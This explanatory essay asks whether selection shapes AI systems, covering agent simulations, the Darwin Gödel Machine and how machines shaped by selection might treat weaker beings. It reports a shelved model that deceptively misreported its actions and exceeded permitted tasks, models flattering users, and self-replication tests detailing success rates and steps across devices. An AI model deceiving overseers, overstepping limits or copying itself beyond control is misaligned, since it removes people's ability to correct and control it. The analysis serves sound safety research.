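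In a similar simulation, how often agents attacked depended on their situation. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks made up 9–14% of actions under moderate pressure to survive. There were no attacks when every agent survived but only some found mates. The agents had no instructions about how to behave in either case, and the paper likewise attributes their behavior to what the model had learned from human text.

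Neither result is evidence that selection produces aggression. In Masumori and Ikegami's world, agents in a run shared one model and one standing prompt, so a parent had almost nothing distinctive to pass on. Births, deaths and scarcity aren't enough for natural selection without heredity. The results do suggest where variation could come from. If models are already capable of both sharing and killing, and a single sentence can bring out one or the other, then selection on prompts could move a population from one behavior to the other without any new behavior having to arise.

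### Selection, learning and role-play

The studies are easy to confuse because several of them use the word "evolution" for different processes.

| Study | What changed | How it changed | Did successful variants leave more copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | The mix of prompts | Rewritten copies of profitable agents replaced bankrupt ones | Yes |
| Vallinder and Hughes | The mix of strategies | The richer half survived and advised new agents | Yes, alongside learning |
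| Zúñiga Bolívar | The mix of attitudes | Better-paid attitudes spread | Yes |
| Willis and colleagues | The mix of models and attitudes | Simulated users copied better-paid users | Yes |
| El and Zou | One model's weights | Training on messages the audience preferred | No |
| Ying and colleagues | One agent's instructions | The agent revised them after a session | No |
| Masumori and Ikegami | Behaviour in the moment | The model responded to its prompt and situation | No inherited differences |

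The distinction affects how an inspector would look for the cause of the agents' behavior. Reading every word that the token market's agents wrote would have revealed no plot and no wish to cheat anyone, because the cause lay in which prompts the software copied. To find it, the inspector would have had to compare the population over time with one in which survival was random. A bidding agent's reasons, by contrast, may appear in its reflections, and rewording the prompt is an easy test for role-play.

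In every study where selection took place, the researchers' software copied the agents, set the criterion for success, supplied the computing power and put the new agents in place. These are breeder scenarios, with an automatic rule in place of the breeder. The Sugarscape agents could choose to reproduce, but their offspring inherited no differences that mattered for selection. None of these studies had agents that both decided for themselves when to copy and passed on altered prompts. Such an experiment looks feasible in a closed simulation, and it would come closer to the ecosystem scenario than any of these studies.

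The experiments also measured accuracy, generosity among equals, and honesty, but provided little evidence about how agents treat anyone weaker. Ying's client is at a disadvantage because it can't check the bidders' claims. The two starving agents on the grid had the same energy and power to kill. Researchers could give one of them less energy or no way to strike back, let the survivors' prompts spread, and compare the attack rate after some generations with that in a neutral run.

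## Which conditions for selection today's AI systems meet

In the experiments, the researchers' software chose which agents to copy, but nobody runs such a program on the AI systems people use every day. Determining whether selection acts on those systems requires checking separately for copying, variation, heredity and differences in success. The answer depends on what counts as an individual.

| Individual | How it leaves copies | What varies | Who mostly decides |
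|---|---|---|---|
| A running instance of a company's model | The company starts more instances | Prompts and stored notes, but not weights | The company, following demand |
| A model with published weights | Anyone downloads, alters and republishes it | Weights, through further training or merging | Thousands of users |
| A company's main model | The company trains a successor | Design, data and training methods | The company |
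| An agent defined by a few text files | Someone, or the agent, copies the files | The wording of the files | Users, and possibly the agent |

### Copying

Copying is the easiest condition to meet. Lo and Zhao count two forms of it, deployment and distillation. Deployment means running the model for users. When a model attracts customers, the company starts more instances of it and has less computing power left for its other models. The number of instances can be large. OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026.

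Instances of one model are a poor population for natural selection to act on. They share weights, so they hardly vary, and most stop when their task is done without producing anything like themselves. They are more like the cells of one body than separate animals. Their number measures how well the model is doing against other models.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The student acquires some of the teacher's behaviour without copying its weights. This is close to the cultural transmission that Lewontin accepted as a form of inheritance.

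A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so a model that its maker regrets may go on leaving descendants.

So far, people do the copying in all these cases, which is enough for selection but not unusual. The theoretical biologist alexwasburne points out in the blog post *A Biologist's Guide to Self-Replicating AI* that most tools in history have replicated through people. The obsidian blade, for example, gave rise to swords, scalpels and butter knives.

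### Variation and heredity

Models with published weights vary a great deal. Users fine-tune them, training them a little further on their own examples. Users also merge models, usually by averaging the weights of models that started from the same base, so a merged model has several parents.

Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg examined the resulting family trees in 2025, using records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. Models in the same family resembled each other more than unrelated models did, so there is heredity. But two models with the same parent tended to be more alike than either was to the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern, because each sibling would have changed in its own way. People who alter the same model seem to change it in similar ways. The study relied on descriptions of the models, such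 as their licences and languages, so it provides little evidence about whether models inherit honesty or flattery.

Heredity through distillation can be hard to detect. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate only lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, but only when the two models had started from the same or a closely matched base. A developer who checks the training data for unwanted traits could therefore miss one that the new model inherits.

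A company's main models are a harder case because developers train each new flagship largely afresh, so it may inherit no weights from the last one. It does inherit designs, data, tests and working methods, and its predecessor increasingly helps to build it. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its model Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. According to Vlădescu's *Inteligența artificială își face urmași* (2026), Claude led about 1% of Anthropic's research and development work in March 2026 and 26% in August, under human supervision, and none of the work was fully autonomous. These figures deserve some caution because Claude agents did the rating. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes the company's forecast that each version of Claude could one day build the next without human involvement.

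A model can help build its successor without passing on its traits. Fixing a fault in the training software leaves little, if any, of the model's character in the new one. The model is more likely to pass on traits when it writes the training examples or grades the new model's answers. The share of code that Claude writes is therefore a poor measure of heredity, and the amount of training data and grading that comes from earlier models would be a better one.

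### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a deliberate attempt to make AI systems evolve. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with one simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read and write software. Because the agent is itself software, it could modify its own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version tests its changes instead.

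In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent studies its own test results, proposes one improvement and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent. The system then gives the new agent a coding test, adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, and discards it otherwise.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its test score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero. Suppose, to simplify, that the chance is proportional to the score divided by one plus the number of children. An agent that scores 50% and has four children then gets a weight of 0.10, while a childless agent that scores 30% gets 0.30, so the system is three times as likely to pick the childless agent even though it scored lower.

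The rule allows poor versions to produce good descendants, and this mattered in the run on SWE-bench, a test built from real software faults. Twice in the line that led to the best agent, an agent scored below its parent. Avida's programs had also passed through harmful mutations on the way to a complex function.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system did worse when the original agent made all the changes or when each change had to build on the latest version.

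The improvements were heritable. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model inside the agents with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of a set of SWE-bench problems and the best descendant solved 59.5%. The advantage was therefore in the inherited code and not just in the model that had written it.

All of Lewontin's conditions hold here, but this is a breeder scenario, as Boudry argued. Zhang and colleagues chose the tests and wrote the rule for picking parents, and the agents could change neither. The language model stayed frozen, so much of what makes an agent capable never varied. The archive also keeps every working agent, and the rule disfavors lines that already have many children, so a successful line can't crowd out the rest as the grasping agents did in the worked example.

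Other researchers have since changed parts of this design. A survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of clades (an ancestor and its descendants). Harris's lineage exponent similarly judges a program by its descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions systems that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. This moves some of the breeder's work into the program, but someone still has to decide what counts as an improvement.

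### Copying without help

An ecosystem scenario requires systems that can copy themselves without human help. The evidence on whether today's AI systems can do this has changed quickly, and nearly all of it comes from tests that were easier than real-world conditions.

In 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on 86 tasks covering skills that a system would need to replicate on its own. It found no credible threat of self-replication. With ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in nine of the 20 on the hardest versions. The models struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running.

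Allowing ten attempts is generous, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time will succeed at least once about half the time if the attempts are independent. A real replicator would also have to complete several steps in a row, and six independent steps that each work 90% of the time will all work only 53% of the time. UK AISI claimed only that a model unable to do the component tasks probably couldn't replicate, not that passing them all would prove it could. The models it tested are now well out of date.

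In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai made a much stronger claim, that two open models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had already crossed the "red line" of self-replication, succeeding in 50% and 90% of trials respectively. The claim is disputed because the models copied themselves under instruction, in an environment the researchers had set up. They didn't have to find or pay for computing power, get past defences or survive an attempt to remove them. The result is better evidence that models can copy themselves than that they could sustain themselves outside a test environment.

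Results from 2026 show AI systems rapidly getting better at copying themselves. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that in tests by Palisade, a research group in Berkeley, the rate of complete copying rose within 12 months from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and says the outcome might look far less scary in a company with even moderate monitoring.

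*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), published by Anthropic on 12 October 2026, warns that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap household devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. Such a replicator would have no central point to switch off. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters (individual weights) can already do many of the separate steps but make mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a more capable model with published weights, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Small models should match it by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

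The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists the limits that Anthropic attached to these results. GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in a closed test network in four trials out of five, but none of the machines required a login, so Zhou and Freeman treat this as an upper bound on real-world success. The test devices were also too small to run the model that directed the copying, so it ran on a separate server. This second limit matters more for selection, since a model hasn't reproduced on a device that can't run it. In another test, a 26-billion-parameter model did run across 15 TV boxes, but at 0.39 tokens a second, or about 13 minutes for a 300-token answer.

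Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. This seems a fair criticism of the tests if self-replication means a model transfers itself to a new machine and runs there. It applies less to the forecast, which concerns future models. The forecast depends on a trend continuing, and Zhou and Freeman call its date a rough estimate. The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* (2026) reports further doubts from experts who think models are too big to move efficiently and couldn't find enough computing power to run independently.

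### From copying to evolving

Even if the forecast is right, a system that copies itself would not necessarily evolve. Selection requires differences among copies, so it could not act on an AI worm whose copies all had the same weights and instructions.

The copies might not stay identical, because an AI agent can write things down. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* describes a test from Anthropic's research in which instances of Qwen3.5-9B, a small Alibaba model, read notes left by earlier instances. By the fifth generation, their success rate had risen from 45% to 84%. This is Lamarckian inheritance, but it isn't evidence of selection, because the rise doesn't require some notes to have left more copies than others. In the Price equation, the rise could belong entirely to the transmission term. Selection would occur if several lines of notes competed for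 the same devices and the lines with better notes spread to more of them.

The online essay *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses agents like those made with the open-source framework OpenClaw. A few text files define such an agent, and a language model running elsewhere does its reasoning. It would be hard for a frontier model to steal its own weights and run them somewhere else, but an agent like this only has to copy its files. According to the essay, evolution would quickly make the problem worse once such agents start spreading, though they are not a likely threat to human existence.

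The expectation is plausible because the files are as easy to copy and reword as the prompts in the market with twenty agents. But these agents rely on outside resources, including a language model. If a company provides that model, it can cut off the agents it finds, so it keeps some of a breeder's control over which ones survive. Agents that run on models with published weights would not face that check.

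Evolution could also be slow at first. Zhou and Freeman expect an early replicator to double its numbers within days. If each generation takes three days, the earlier example's one-in-a-million variant, with its 10% advantage, would need about 435 days to reach half the population, which would give defenders considerable time to act. Useful notes could spread much faster, since agents can share them without waiting for a better lineage to outgrow the others.

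### A model that its developer rejected

For now, people do most of the selecting. OpenAI, for example, planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back.

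Boudry's argument about domestication predicts this. A developer found a bad trait before release and gave up, or at least postponed, the income from a product it had planned to put into ChatGPT. Hendrycks expects competition to determine such choices. It evidently didn't in this case, though OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after a series of security incidents. A single refusal can't show how often developers miss such traits, because nobody hears about the traits that tests fail to catch.

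OpenAI reportedly kept the base model, the result of the first and largest stage of training, for further training. If so, it rejected one version without ending the lineage. Developers shape a model's conduct in later stages of training. If those stages produced the deceptive tendency, OpenAI can start again from the base model and may lose the tendency altogether. If the tendency came from the base model, the successor starts with it too, and more training might remove it or might only teach the model to hide it from the tests. If the model learns to hide it, selection by the developer would favour what Lo and Zhao call the display type.

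The faults may also be connected to the model's persistence. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. A model that persists through obstacles may also be more inclined to treat the limits of its permission as another obstacle. If the two traits are correlated, every developer that selects for persistence will also select for overreach and will have to keep correcting it. One model isn't enough to establish the correlation, but developers could look for it across the versions they have already tested.

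### A model that its users wanted back

In the other case, customers pushed the developer to keep a model. GPT-4o was OpenAI's main chatbot model from 2024. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other signals that limited flattery. Small trials before release had suggested that users liked the new version.

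OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the model and others because they preferred its style, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. In January 2026, OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, despite renewed protests.

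Customers can therefore keep a model running after its developer has decided to replace it. GPT-4o lasted longer than OpenAI had planned because users liked it, and it didn't have to want this or do anything to bring it about. Hendrycks gives a similar example of a family that won't delete an imitation of a dead relative. But survival is only part of fitness, and OpenAI still made the final decision about GPT-4o, whose devoted users were too small a group to outweigh the rest.

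The campaign may have had more effect on the model's successors. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A trait that customers liked in one model influenced the design of later ones, which is a weak form of heredity that works through people. It isn't clear that the trait was flattery. Users also praised GPT-4o's warmth and its help with creative writing, and a developer might keep the warmth and drop the flattery if the two can be separated.

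The April episode is better evidence that customers select for flattery, because users' ratings went directly into training. OpenAI, acting as the breeder, noticed the result and reversed it. It could do so because the flattery was strong enough to be obvious to anyone who used the model. Milder flattery that pleased people a little more but made the advice slightly worse might have stayed.

### Why selection may still be weak

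Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in his 2007 essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that competing and sometimes failing isn't enough to make companies evolve the way animals do. Selection builds complex adaptations only if traits pass on accurately over many generations and much of the population is newly born in each one. Companies seldom have offspring, and a spin-off may not resemble its parent much, since the chief executive can't be copied. If descendants stop resembling their ancestors after about four generations, only about four generations of selection can add up.

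Yudkowsky accepts that bad companies go bankrupt and that the remaining ones are more competent on average. He compares this to stars. Short-lived stars are less likely to be visible on a given night, but a long-lived star doesn't make other stars burn longer.

AI models have also had few generations. OpenAI's main line had six numbered generations between 2018 and 2026. For comparison, Yudkowsky uses a standard estimate that a gene with a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. The table shows how far a trait would spread from a starting share of 10% if it were inherited perfectly.

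| Successions | Share with a 3% advantage | Share with a 50% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.4% | 45.8% |
| 25 | 18.9% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 68.1% | nearly 100% |

A large advantage can matter over five successions, but a small one needs far more. The small number of generations is therefore a good reason to doubt that selection has built anything complicated in today's models, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it has made an existing trait more common.

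Selection is also less reliable when there are few competitors. As a rough rule in population genetics, chance outweighs any advantage smaller than one divided by the population size. If ten lineages of frontier models compete, the fate of a lineage with an advantage below about 10% depends mostly on chance events such as a lawsuit, a resignation or a failed training run.

Imperfect heredity weakens selection further. Animal breeders use a simple equation for this:

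change in the next generation = heritability × difference between the chosen parents and the average

If developers build only on models that flatter users 10 percentage points more often than average, and heritability is 0.3, the next generation will flatter users 3 points more often. Nobody knows the heritability of any behavioural trait for a flagship model trained largely from scratch. Designers can also change a trait by more than 3 points in a single training run, on purpose or by accident, which could easily outweigh the effect of selection.

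The comparison with companies doesn't hold for models with published weights, because anyone can copy a file of weights perfectly, while a company can't copy its staff. A fine-tuned version also keeps most of its parent's weights. Generations can be weeks apart, and there are many candidates for selection. Agents made of text files could go through generations even faster. By Yudkowsky's criteria, these models and agents are more promising places to look for evolution than the few well-known flagship models.

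His argument also concerns what selection can build without help. In AI development, engineers supply complex designs, so selection doesn't have to build them from small mutations. It only has to affect which designs survive, and a few generations of strong market pressure can do that.

### What would show evolution

To show that selection is acting on AI systems, an observer would need records of which systems descend from which, a measurement of some trait in parents and descendants, and a count of the descendants each parent left. A rising number of running instances isn't evidence of selection, since a company can add identical ones. Agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, but the break-ins are evidence of selection only if inherited differences affected which agents people or programs copied.

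Many models in public libraries already name the model they came from, so researchers could test a large set of them for flattery and apply the Price equation. Suppose that 20 of 100 models flatter their users and have three descendants each, while the other 80 average 1.75 each. The flattering models then produce 60 of the 200 descendants, or 30%, so selection has added 10 percentage points to their original 20% share. If 36% of the descendants flatter when tested, the other six points came from people's changes to the models.

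Most of the descendants in such libraries come from a few models, so one popular model that happened to flatter could produce this result by chance. Researchers would have to find the same pattern in several unrelated families. Flatterers might also be popular because they were larger or better at coding, in which case flattery would be spreading only because it occurred alongside those traits. Comparing models of similar size and ability would help to show whether flattery itself made them popular.

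Even a clear result of this kind could be a breeder scenario, in which people choose flattering models because they like them. Evolution that nobody directs would require the trait to spread over many generations because of its own effect on copying, without any developer or user choosing systems for it.

Investigators could look for selection among unaided replicators the way doctors look for drug resistance. They would collect samples of the files or weights from infected machines before and after an attempt to remove the replicators. If the survivors shared an inherited difference that had been rare before the attempt, and that difference became common as the population recovered, selection would be the likely explanation. Investigators would also have to rule out the possibility that a person had released an improved version.

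## How machines shaped by selection would treat weaker beings

Suppose that selection did act on AI systems, and that some of them became far more capable than people. They might still do people no harm. Humans are themselves a product of natural selection, and they poison rats, cut down the forests where orangutans live, raise chickens in crowded sheds and pay for surgery on their cats. These are four different ways of treating a weaker being, and different conditions favour each. ("Weaker beings" here means humans, animals or less capable AI systems that can't match a given machine in force, skill or bargaining power.)

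| Outcome | What the stronger side does | When this helps it leave more copies |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Destroys or disables the weaker on purpose | The weaker are a threat, or hold something worth seizing |
| Displacement | Uses up space, energy or materials that the weaker need | Both sides need the same resources |
| Exploitation | Keeps the weaker alive for what they provide, on its own terms | The weaker provide it more cheaply than anything else could |
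| Care | Spends resources on the wellbeing of the weaker | The help brings some return |

Machines can displace people by taking up land and electricity, without having any attitude towards them. A person who starves because machines have covered the farmland is no better off than one whom machines attacked, but inspectors who looked only for hostile intentions would miss the displacement.

Selection gives little reason to expect cruelty for its own sake. Hurting beings that hold nothing useful and threaten nobody takes effort and produces no extra copies. Even an attack that frees useful resources may leave the attacker worse off. Suppose that 100 machine lineages share a region, and one of them uses 1 unit of resources to drive out people whose land and power are worth 50. If all the lineages share the gains equally, the attacker gets back only 0.5, a net loss of 0.5, while each rival gains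 0.5. If the attacker can keep everything it clears, it gets the full 50. A lineage that displaces people seldom has to share the gains, because it normally keeps the land it builds on.

### When helping evolves

Kinship, reciprocity, partner choice and mutual dependence explain much of the helping that biologists observe. The robots that Waibel and colleagues evolved followed Hamilton's rule, under which a helpful trait spreads when rb is greater than c. Here r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, b is the recipient's gain in expected offspring, and c is the helper's loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives r as 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for full cousins. Help that lowers an animal's own expected offspring by one therefore has to add more than two to a sibling's total, or more than eight to a cousin's. Between a person and a machine, r is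 about zero, so no benefit to the person would be large enough for kinship to favor helping.

Biologists have seldom tested the rule in wild animals. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, studied small birds that help to raise other birds' chicks and found that helping reduces the helpers' own chances of survival.

Hendrycks remarks that people are much more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that nobody would want AI systems to treat people the way people treat cows. (His paper states Hamilton's inequality the wrong way round, but the correct version supports his conclusion.)

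Kinship matters here only because it makes the recipient of help likely to carry the helpful trait too. The encyclopedia shows this with a game in which two altruists score 11 each and two selfish players score 5 each. In a mixed pair, the selfish player scores 20 and the altruist 0. If half of the players are altruists and pairs form at random, altruists average 5.5 and selfish players 12.5. Altruists average more than selfish players only if both types meet their own kind in more than about 77% of encounters.

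Language models learn from human writing, but the resemblance this creates isn't enough for selection to favor machines that help people. *The inclusive fitness controversy* explains that Hamilton's rule, in its most general form, also covers resemblances that don't come from kinship. But the resemblance has to be in the trait that is spreading, and the help has to produce more copies of that trait. If a machine saves a person's life, that person doesn't go on to produce machines with the same disposition, unless people decide to copy the machines that help them.

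Reciprocity works between unrelated individuals, even those of different species. It requires that the two sides meet repeatedly, recognise each other and stop helping those who cheat. If a helper gives up 1 unit and may later get back 3, it gains on average when the chance of a return is above one in three. If it can get back only 0.5, it loses however reliable the partner is. Hendrycks expects people to end up with little to offer machines, and compares their position to that of ravens. People rarely cooperate with ravens because they have no strong reciprocal relationship with them.

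Reciprocity is also hard to evolve from nothing. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes one experiment in which unrelated robots could remember how often their partner had freed them when they were stuck. No reciprocity appeared in ten simulations of 2,000 generations each. The researchers then bred reciprocating robots on purpose and found that at least 15 mutations separated them from selfish ones. The first of those mutations did harm, because robots with only some of them got stuck against their partners or failed to eat.

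Reciprocity could last once it existed. When the researchers added about one well-made reciprocator per generation, helping persisted in all 15 runs. But when they started with robots that helped everyone unconditionally, helping soon declined. If this carries over to AI systems, developers would do better to build in conditional helpfulness than to wait for it to evolve, and a population that starts out kind to everyone might not stay that way.

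### Choosing partners and needing them

The weak can do better if they can leave. Biologists compare this to a market, and *Biological trade and markets* calls partner choice its pivotal mechanism. In paper wasps, for example, low-ranking females forage for a group led by a dominant female. In *Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps*, researchers removed nests and released one wasp from each. At least 24 of 32 recent joiners and 17 of 34 established subordinates found another group or started one with others. When subordinates had more such options, they did less work for their current group.

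People who can choose among many AI providers have a similar advantage, and they don't necessarily choose the most capable partner. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, Raihani and Barclay (2016) asked people to choose between a rich but stingy partner and a poor but fair one. Participants tended to prefer the fair one. Fairness towards people can therefore help an AI system spread while people do the choosing.

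This protection is incomplete. According to *Game theory in biology*, partner switching can also help cheats, who can exploit one partner and move on to the next. An AI system that deals with millions of strangers has many others to move on to. And if machines no longer need human customers, people's preference for one machine over another won't affect them.

*Mating First, Mating More*, a study of wild prosimians (the primate group that includes lemurs), distinguishes dominance, which is power based on force, from leverage, which is power that comes from having something the other side needs and can't take by force. A weaker being can have a good deal of leverage, as cleaner fish do on coral reefs, where they eat parasites from inside the mouths of much larger fish. If a predator attacks during a cleaning, the large fish waits for the cleaner to get out before fleeing, even though swallowing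 it would be quicker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the biologist Robert Trivers explained this by the value of future cleanings to the large fish.

The cleaner fish can't punish anyone, but it is safe because the large fish will need cleaning again. It would presumably lose that safety if large fish found another way to get rid of parasites. People have leverage over AI systems today because they build the chips, run the power stations and decide what to pay for. They lose some of that leverage with each of these tasks that machines take over.

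### What care costs

Suppose that two machine lineages start at the same size. One cares for people and grows by 9% per period, and the other doesn't and grows by 10%. The ratio of the caring type to its rival then shrinks by a factor of 1.09/1.10 each period. After n periods, the odds of finding the caring type, which start at one to one, are

(1.09/1.10)ⁿ

and they halve about every 76 periods. After 760 periods, they are about one to a thousand.

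The caring lineage still grows, however, reaching about 700 times its original size after 76 periods, while its rival reaches about 1,400 times its own. Whether people are in danger at that point depends on what the rival does with its resources and whether the caring lineage can keep and defend its own.

The example also assumes that care always takes the same proportion of the lineage's growth. Looking after a stable human population might instead take a fixed amount. Let both lineages start with 100 units and grow by 10%, and let the caring one spend 1 unit per period on people. It grows by 9% in the first period, exactly as before. But as it gets larger, the same unit matters less, and its size after n periods is

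10 + 90 × 1.1ⁿ

compared with 100 × 1.1ⁿ for its rival. The caring lineage ends up 10% smaller than the other, and the gap then stops widening.

| Situation | Caring share after 76 periods | After 152 | After 760 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care always lowers growth from 10% to 9% | 33% | 20% | 0.1% |
| The same, but growth and turnover stop after 76 periods | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Care takes a fixed 1 unit per period | 47% | 47% | 47% |
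| Care brings a reward that raises growth to 11% | 67% | 80% | 99.9% |

When resources are plentiful, a fixed amount of care takes a smaller share of what the machines have, and a lineage that cares for people can grow even while its share of the machine population falls. But if the human population grows as fast as the machines do, or if people's needs rise with what machines can provide, care still takes a similar share of the machines' resources.

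In the second row, growth stops because the lineages have divided up everything and each keeps its share. Even with a fixed total, the caring machines dwindle if machines still wear out and compete to fill the vacancies, just as the restrained agents dwindled when only 100 places existed.

A reward worth two percentage points of growth would reverse the result. It could come from customers or governments, or from the kind of human support that sustains coexistence in Lo and Zhao's model. Whoever provides it must have something the machines value, so the reward is least dependable when people are weakest.

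### Animals that people no longer fear or need

Tigers and gorillas are stronger than people, but Hendrycks points out that their survival now depends entirely on human decisions. People have hunted some wild species to extinction but have harmed many more by turning habitats into farms and towns. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that the world's livestock together weigh more than ten times as much as all its wild mammals.

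People have also come to care more for other species. Americans had exterminated wolves in nearly all of the United States outside Alaska by the mid-twentieth century. In 1995, when few voters depended on livestock that a wolf might eat, the government began returning wolves to Yellowstone National Park. People also set aside reserves when they are rich enough to leave land unused. Those who vote for such protections usually give up little, and the protections came after most of the displacement.

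Measured by population, the chicken is one of the most successful birds in history, with more than 20 billion alive at any time. People keep chickens for meat and eggs. Most of those raised for meat live for about six weeks, and breeders have selected them for fast growth, which often leaves them with painful legs. Exploitation can thus raise a species' numbers while making its members' lives worse. A human population that machines maintained for some purpose might also be large, whether or not its members lived well.

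The comparison is limited because machines wouldn't need to eat people. They might want human labour, human judgements to learn from, or human owners and directors to satisfy the law. Each of these would give machines a reason, though perhaps only a temporary one, to keep some people alive and cooperative, but not necessarily free.

Butler hoped that machines would treat people as people treat horses. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules when numbers peaked in the 1910s, but only about 3 million by 1960. Farmers replaced them because tractors did the work more cheaply, not because they had turned against horses. Owners sold old animals for slaughter and bred fewer new ones. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark observed that British working horses could always have stayed in work at some wage, but that wage was too low to pay for their feed.

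The decline of horses is a poor forecast of what will happen to people, who, unlike horses, can own land, learn a new trade, vote and object, and who designed the machines. It does show how much a population's welfare can depend on its usefulness when it has no other source of support, and that a steep decline can happen without hatred or an attack. Some owners kept horses because they liked riding, and the number of horses in the United States later recovered somewhat.

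### Parasites and partners

Boudry noted that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, but they can still be very deadly. The first strain of the myxoma virus, which Australian authorities released in 1950 to control rabbits, killed more than 99% of those it infected. Within a few years, milder strains had become the most common because the rabbits they infected lived longer and passed on more virus.

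But the milder strains still killed most of the rabbits they infected. Selection favoured the degree of harm that spread the virus best. Machines that depended on people might likewise restrain themselves only enough to keep people productive.

Parasites tend to be milder when they pass from parent to offspring, because their spread then depends on the host reproducing. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines a similar arrangement for people and AI systems, in which a society gives each child a device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. Families that did well with their AI systems would have more children, and those children would receive copies of the same systems. Selection could then act on person and machine together.

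Evolution has several times turned independent organisms into parts of a larger one, as when two microbes joined to form the complex cell that animals and plants are made of. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) summarises a 2025 opinion article in which Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that growing dependence could likewise make humans parts of an entity that AI coordinates. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes people supplying the reproduction and energy while AI serves as the information hub. Rainey and Hochberg call this scenario speculative, and they separately warn that AI evolving on Darwinian principles could become uncontrollable.

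Merging into a single evolutionary individual is about the best protection biology offers a weaker partner, since anything that stops one part from reproducing stops the other too. But the weaker partner can still lose its freedom. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, gives the example of two microbes that merged. One became the ancestor of the cell's nucleus, which holds most of the genes. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy but has lost most of its own genes and is subordinate to the nucleus. Humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, essential but not in charge, even if they started the partnership.

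Hochberg told the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology that such a change wouldn't necessarily be threatening, because many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. That is true of cells, but people, unlike cells, have plans of their own. They might reasonably object to an arrangement that kept them alive and fertile but took away their say in what to do.

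Rainey also considers two looser arrangements. In one, central AI systems that never reproduce shape the conditions in which people live and have children. In the other, AI lineages reproduce separately and form partnerships with people, as in an ordinary symbiosis. The partners' interests could then diverge, so each side would need ways to police or punish the other, or to choose a different partner. The weaker side would struggle to do any of these.

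He thinks businesses could be an early case, although they seldom reproduce now. If a company's routines, training and decisions were all encoded in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place and recruit new people to work with it. Competition might then favour the combinations of system and people that copy best, and a business would train and keep the people who complied with the system. This would be exploitation as the term is used here, even though the people would be well fed and employed.

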